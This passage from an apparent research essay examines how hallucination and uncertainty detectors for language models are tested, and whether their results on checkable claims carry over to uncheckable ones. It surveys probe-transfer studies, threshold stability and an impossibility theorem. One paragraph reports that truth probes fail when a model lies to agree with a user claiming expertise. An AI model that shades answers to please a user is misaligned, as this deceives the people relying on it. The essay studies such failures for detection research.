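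Claude's own literature search couldn't have found unpublished work. The public announcement brought out a rival claim within days, but few of the answers in a test would attract that much attention. For the others, a specialist would have to search the literature and perhaps ask colleagues. Only answers that turn out to be correct would need this check, so the work stays manageable when most answers are false.

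### Where post-cutoff facts are a fair stand-in

Using answers new to the model in place of answers new to everyone works best for an evidence checker that looks for direct support. A library that ends in 2024 contains the same documents whether or not somebody confirms a finding in 2026, so the checker has the same material for a later fact as for a discovery. The model's grounds for its answer matter only if the checker also examines the premises, as KnowHD does, because a guess comes with no sound premises for the documents to support.

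For uncertainty detectors, a post-cutoff test can be fair if the model reaches its correct answers in roughly the way it would reach a discovery. This matters because a detector might, for example, flag 10% of the correct answers the model worked out and 90% of those it guessed.

| Correct answers | Worked out | Guessed | Flagged | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in a post-cutoff test | 30 | 70 | 3 + 63 | 66% |
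| 100 discoveries | 90 | 10 | 9 + 9 | 18% |

The detector is the same in both rows, but the test would make it look far worse at accepting discoveries than it is. A researcher can reduce this error by choosing findings that follow from older papers and by asking questions with many possible answers. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions with three options each will get about 333 right. If each question has 200 equally likely options, it will get about five right, so most correct answers in such a test would have some basis other than luck.

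The rewording test from Kim and colleagues could also help to separate answers that a model has worked out from guesses. It would be partly circular for testing semantic entropy, though, because an answer that survives rewording is one that the model repeats, and semantic entropy already gives better scores to repeated answers. A model that repeats the same guess under every wording would also seem to have worked it out. Having an expert read the model's reasoning would be a more independent check, but it would cost more.

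Facts the model has no grounds to believe are a poor test of any detector that relies only on the model, because nothing in the model can separate such a fact from a well-made false version of it. If the detector flags 80% of a mix of true and false versions, it will flag about 80% of the true ones. It couldn't avoid these false flags without also passing more false statements. A high false-flag rate on election results therefore shows mainly that the detector flags statements when the model lacks the relevant information, which many users would want.

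Using post-cutoff facts in place of undiscovered ones is hardest to justify for probes. An uncertainty detector computes its score from a known formula, but nobody can say in advance which features of the activations a probe has learned to use. If a probe flags a post-cutoff fact, the cause could be an unfamiliar name, the model's lack of grounds for the claim, or the newness of the conclusion. Of these, only the newness would necessarily be present in a sound discovery. The test would be much fairer if it used findings that the model can derive and stated them with familiar names. The probe's flag rate on these findings should be reported separately from its rate on other recent facts.

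A validator, like an uncertainty detector, can lack grounds for its assessment, but for a validator the relevant knowledge is that of the model acting as judge. If the judge was trained before a finding was made, it has to assess the argument without having read the result. Such a finding can stand in for a new discovery if the answer comes with an argument, but a bare prediction about an election can't, because it gives the judge nothing to check.

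Even when the library and the models are old enough and the answer has good grounds, an answer new only to the model still differs from one new to everyone, because it comes from a finding that people thought worth investigating. As in the date-split tests of literature-based discovery, this makes a detector biased toward conventional claims look better than it should. Including recent findings that contradicted earlier reviews, and calculating the false-flag rate for them separately, would partly correct this.

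## Whether results on checkable claims carry over to other claims

Every substitute answer key contains only claims that someone or something has checked. Humanity's Last Exam has answers that an expert could write down, TruthHypo uses relations that fit into a database, First Proof includes only problems with short proofs, and Lean can check only formal statements. Waiting for claims to be settled covers more subjects, but the claims that are easiest to check are still settled first. People most need a detector for claims that nobody can check, such as a model's account of why people abandoned an ancient city or how a rare disease developed in one patient.

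There is a reasonable case that results carry over. A detector works from an answer's text, its token probabilities or the model's activations, and none of these changes when someone becomes able to check the claim. Similarly, shops test their scales with known weights and then use them to weigh goods whose weight is unknown. If a model represents truth in the same way in every subject, a probe that finds this representation on checkable claims should also work on other claims.

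The argument against assuming that results carry over is that checkable claims are an unusual sample. They tend to be short and definite, and many need only a step or two of reasoning. A detector may rely on features that correlate with truth only in such claims, and a threshold that works for them may be too high or too low for longer or vaguer ones.

No experiment can measure accuracy on unlabeled claims, but researchers can train a detector on one kind of checkable claim and test it on another. Nie and colleagues' check on 30 answered questions was a small test of this kind. Failure would be evidence that the detector won't work on claims even less like those it was trained on, but success would be only moderate evidence that it works on claims nobody can yet check, because both kinds of claim in the test are checkable.

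### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, used RAGTruth, a collection of 17,790 responses labelled by human annotators, to study detectors that read a model's internal representations. The responses answer questions from supplied passages, summarise news, or describe a business from structured data. A hallucination here is mostly a statement that the supplied material doesn't support, which is the older meaning of the word.

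ReDeEP, a leading detector, had an AUROC of 0.73 on LLaMA-2 7B's responses to the three tasks combined, but only 0.64, 0.58 and 0.40 on the tasks separately. This is probably because 86% of the business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52% and 46% of the responses in the other two tasks, so a detector can score well just by identifying which task a response came from. A rule that flags every business description and nothing else scored 0.71, even though it wrongly flags every business description that has no hallucinations.

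Dubanowska and colleagues then took five detectors that they had trained or tuned on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages that they had not used in training.

| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Classifier on sparse-autoencoder features | 0.71 | 0.48 |
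| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |

All five fell to about chance. The labels may explain some of the fall, since a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with reference answers. They can't explain the low scores across tasks within RAGTruth, where human annotators supplied all the labels. There, a logistic regression trained on one task scored between 0.45 and 0.56 on the others. But it scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on its own task, so even a fall to chance would have been small.

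### PARALLAX and benchmarks solvable from wording

*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detection methods on six datasets using Llama-3.3-70B, and ran a few of them on 11 other models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct and a hallucinated answer. The study added a control that compares the texts of the two answers, without using the model, to test whether wording alone reveals the label. This control scored 0.98 on HaluEval, one of the four. The study's probe, DRIFT, scored 0.96 on the same dataset, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

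The false twins proposed for unpublished results need the same control, because whoever writes the false version may leave traces in its wording.

In the other two datasets, RAGTruth and HaluBench, the prompt doesn't contain the answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but their results table lists one method at 0.78 and another at 0.39. Even on a held-out fifth of the 500 RAGTruth responses, a detector with no signal would score between about 0.38 and 0.62 in 95% of tests, so the 0.78 is unlikely to be luck. Most of the methods, though apparently not all, scored close to 0.5.

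Results were better on HaluBench. SAPLMA and DRIFT, both probes trained on labelled answers, scored 0.91 there, and averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. The text-only control complicates this result too, because its HaluBench score is 0.77 in the table but about 0.50 elsewhere in the paper. If 0.77 is right, wording could explain much of the probes' success.

Those scores come from training and testing on different parts of the same dataset. In a separate comparison, DRIFT was trained on one whole dataset and tested on the others. After training on HaluBench, it scored 0.80 on that dataset and between 0.48 and 0.60 on the other five. The best transfer was from HaluEval to HaluBench, at 0.73. Three other probes scored below 0.35 on HaluBench, so they usually rated a correct answer as riskier than a false one. These three had done no better than chance on their own datasets, so they may have learned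 nothing worth transferring. But a user who relied on one of them would lose more correct answers than a user who flagged answers at random.

### Where probes transferred well

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) offers the best case for carry-over. It tested probes on true and false statements of five types: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and ethical judgements. A probe trained on only one type also worked well on the other four. Given carry-over between types this different, one might hope that a probe trained on checkable claims would also work on uncheckable ones.

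The same probes almost completely failed, with an AUROC of about 0.55, when the model lied to agree with a user who claimed expertise or because the user had asked it to pretend to be dishonest. A scientist who tells a model which hypothesis she favours might well get an answer changed to agree with her.

A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them. So the activations do contain a direction that tracks truth across these domains, and training on one domain can miss it. However, finding it took labels from every domain. Ying and colleagues also found a measure that predicts almost perfectly how well a probe transfers ($R^2 = 0.98$):

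$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $w_A$ is the direction the probe learned in its training domain, $w_B$ is the direction a probe learns in the new domain, and $\Sigma$ describes how activations vary in the new domain. Computing $\Sigma$ takes no labels, but learning $w_B$ requires them, so the measure can't predict whether a probe will work on claims that nobody can label.

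Ordinary cosine similarity, which leaves out $\Sigma$, predicted transfer much less well ($R^2 = 0.56$). *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports a cosine similarity below 0.5 for most pairs of probes from different tasks. Given that result, the low similarity is weak evidence against transfer by itself. The paper's finding that the probes generally failed when applied to a new task is stronger evidence.

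Good transfer may also be partly due to similar test material. Gemini-3-Pro wrote the statements for four of the five types of truth, so they may share a style. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) likewise notes that Marks and Tegmark's earlier, successful transfer experiments stayed within similar categories of knowledge.

### Extra steps of reasoning

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) kept the subject fixed and made the claims harder. Some claims were about which country a city is in, and others were equations. They trained probes on 70% of each set, then tested them on the remaining 30% and on sets left out of training entirely. The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B.

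| Type of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| One fact | "The city of Paris is in France." |
| Counting over two cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille." |
| Counting over five cities | "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| Three operations | (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 |

A probe trained on one-operation equations worked surprisingly well on a different subject, with an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities. This is some evidence that probes respond to more than whether a name is familiar, although sums of small numbers are familiar too.

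Adding steps lowered scores much more. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, whereas a probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained usable information about whether the count was right, but the first probe didn't detect it. Similarly, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

A discovery usually takes several steps, so a probe could pass a test on thousands of simple facts and still do little better than chance on a conclusion that a model derived from them. But Poulis and colleagues gave small models finished statements and didn't let them write out their reasoning. A larger model that reasons in writing before it answers might represent the conclusion more clearly. Their harder statements were also longer, so length could explain part of the effect.

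Whether a probe's results carry over also depends on which layer of the model it uses. In some early layers, a probe trained on statements such as "Paris is in France" classified nearly all similar statements correctly but got nearly all of their negated versions wrong. In the middle layers, it did well on both. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested the idea that transfer to negated statements depends more on the language model than on the probe.

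### From short questions to long texts

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, ran a test closer to everyday use. They trained probes on seven sets of short questions and applied them to individual claims in longer texts about 500 people, places, works and events, using no labels from the longer texts. Some probes still gave a useful signal and did about as well as semantic entropy with five samples, but performance was modest and in some subjects close to chance.

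Probes that used raw activations did best on familiar data, but performance dropped less when the data changed for probes that used summaries, such as the ten highest token probabilities. The detector that scores best on known answers could therefore transfer badly.

AUROC also leaves out the threshold, which a user has to set. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) chose thresholds for 19 methods on one dataset and applied them to another. They set each threshold to catch a target share of false answers, measured how far the share caught on the second dataset was from the target, and averaged the gap over all possible targets. The table shows four methods on Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA. P(True) prompts the model to classify its answer as true or false, and INSIDE compares activations across repeated answers.

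| Method | Threshold from TriviaQA | From Natural Questions | From school mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 points | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| SAPLMA | 4.6 | 2.9 | 14.2 |
| P(True) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| INSIDE | 4.0 | 9.6 | 29.5 |

Semantic entropy was among the most stable methods, which fits the argument that a fixed formula carries over better than a learned one. The gaps are differences in false answers caught, so they don't show how much the rate of wrongly flagged correct answers changed, though a misplaced threshold changes that rate too.

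F1 scores can mislead in such comparisons when hallucinations are much rarer in one set of answers than in the other. In the *HalluScan* (2026) benchmark, 93% of scientific answers were hallucinations, but only 2.5% of answers to commonsense questions were. Thresholds from the scientific questions gave an F1 score of about 0.06 on the commonsense ones. F1 combines the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations with the share of hallucinations that are flagged. Flagging every commonsense answer would give 0.05, so the low score mostly reflects how rare hallucinations were. A false-flag rate avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers.

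### A theorem about what detectors can learn

In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) modeled detection as a game and asked whether it is possible even with unlimited time and computing power.

- There is a list of possible worlds, each of which fixes which statements are true. One of them is the real world.
- The model is the set of all statements it can output. It hallucinates if any of them is false in the real world.
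- At each step, the detector receives one true statement. Every true statement appears eventually, in an order that an adversary chooses.
- The detector can ask whether the model outputs a given statement, and whether a statement is true in a given possible world. It then guesses whether the model hallucinates.
- It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right, whatever the real world and the model.

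By the theorem, a detector can succeed for a list of worlds exactly when a learner could identify the real world from the same true statements. The "if" direction is easy to prove, since anyone who knows the real world can search the model's outputs for a statement that is false in it.

For the other direction, suppose a successful detector exists, and run it on each possible world as if that world were a model. If a candidate world lacks some true statement, that statement eventually appears among the examples and rules the candidate out. If it contains all the truths and some falsehoods, the examples never rule it out, but the detector eventually reports that it hallucinates. The first candidate on the list that passes both tests is the real world. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which lists allow a learner to identify the real world from examples, and few lists meet her condition.

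A small case shows the difficulty. Suppose that a property holds either for every whole number or only up to some limit, and that the model claims it for every number. The adversary shows the detector the number 1 over and over. The limit might be 1, so the detector must eventually guess that the model hallucinates. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats both numbers until the detector makes that guess again, then adds 3, and so on. In the end every number has appeared, so the model was right all along, but the detector never stopped accusing it. (The paper's own illustration, in which the true statements are the multiples of an unknown number, doesn't work, because the smallest number shown eventually gives the answer away.)

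Giving the detector labelled false statements removes the difficulty for every list of worlds. The detector waits for a statement labelled false and reports a hallucination if the model outputs it. In the small case, it waits for a number that lacks the property.

This second result assumes that every statement eventually gets a label and that no label is wrong. Uncheckable claims break the first assumption. If a model's only false outputs are claims that nobody can label, the detector will report forever that the model doesn't hallucinate. A better strategy wouldn't always help, because two possible worlds might agree on every checkable claim and differ on an uncheckable one that the model makes. A detector that receives only checkable claims would have the same evidence in both worlds, so it would be wrong in one of them. It could succeed only if something connects the two kinds of claim,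 such as a theory that implies claims of both kinds.

Karbasi and colleagues regard the negative result as a strong sign that detection is even harder in practice, because their assumptions about data and computing power are so generous. But their standard of success is much stricter than a user's. The detector in their game must determine whether a model ever hallucinates, and we already know that real models do. A user wants to know whether one answer is false, and can tolerate some errors. The detector in the game also has no access to token probabilities or activations, so the theorem doesn't rule out uncertainty detectors or probes, or set a minimum false-flag rate for them. The theorem does support collecting labelled false claims as well as true ones.

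### One detector on every answer key

The transfer studies mostly compare AUROC on ordinary datasets. A test for correct answers nobody yet knows would use the same detector with each substitute answer key and compare how often it wrongly flags correct answers.

1. Set the threshold on ordinary known questions, for example where the detector flags 10% of correct answers.
2. Run the detector on all five kinds of answer key without changing anything.
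3. Report the false-flag rate for each key with a 95% interval, and the miss rate beside it. Otherwise a detector that flagged nothing would appear to agree perfectly with itself.
4. Add well-known answers in the same format to each key, such as long-established gene relations or textbook theorems. If the detector flags these just as often, the format is probably responsible, not the newness of the claim.

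The existing keys differ greatly in size. The table shows the Wilson confidence interval for each key if the detector flagged about a fifth of the correct answers, assuming the answers are independent.

| Answer key | Correct answers | Flagged | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, from the *UQ* experiment | 65 | 13 | 12% to 31% |
| TruthHypo, GPT-4o-mini with both sources | 796 | 159 | 17% to 23% |
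| First Proof, second and third batches | 40 | 8 | 10% to 35% |
| OEIS Open, handed statements | 147 | 29 | 14% to 27% |
| Unsolved questions, checked answers | 11 | 2 | 5% to 48% |

The last row has a further flaw, since all 11 answers had already passed a validator.

With samples this small, the test would reveal only large differences. If the detector flagged 13 of the 65 exam answers and 16 of the 40 First Proof solutions, the gap would be 20 percentage points, with an interval from about 2 to 38 points.

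Using the same detector throughout is also difficult. A validator can assess any answer, but a model recent enough to follow a First Proof solution was probably trained on TruthHypo's findings from 2024. Uncertainty detectors and probes need one model to answer every question, and models small enough for cheap experiments would solve few research problems. The organisers would need biomedical relations and proofs newer than all the models involved.

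If the rates were similar and their intervals narrow, the detector's treatment of true claims would seem not to depend much on the subject or on how people check it. It would then be sensible to guess a similar rate for unchecked claims of comparable length and difficulty. Overlapping intervals alone wouldn't justify that guess, because wide intervals, such as 5% to 48%, can overlap even when the rates are very different.

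If the rates clearly differed, nobody could quote one false-flag rate for the detector. A user would have to choose the key that most resembles the claims being checked, or assume the highest of the five rates. A pattern across the keys could still be useful. For example, if the rate rose with the number of reasoning steps in all five keys, a user could expect more false flags on a long argument than on a single fact.

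Recording how much work each label took would help show whether results carry over to claims that nobody can check. Some labels take seconds of computing, while others take several expert readings or weeks in a laboratory. If the false-flag rate stayed level as the work increased, it would be more plausible that the rate also holds for uncheckable claims. But if the detector flagged 10% of the true claims that took a minute to check, 25% of those that took a day and 40% of those that took a month, it would be unwise to expect 10% on uncheckable claims.
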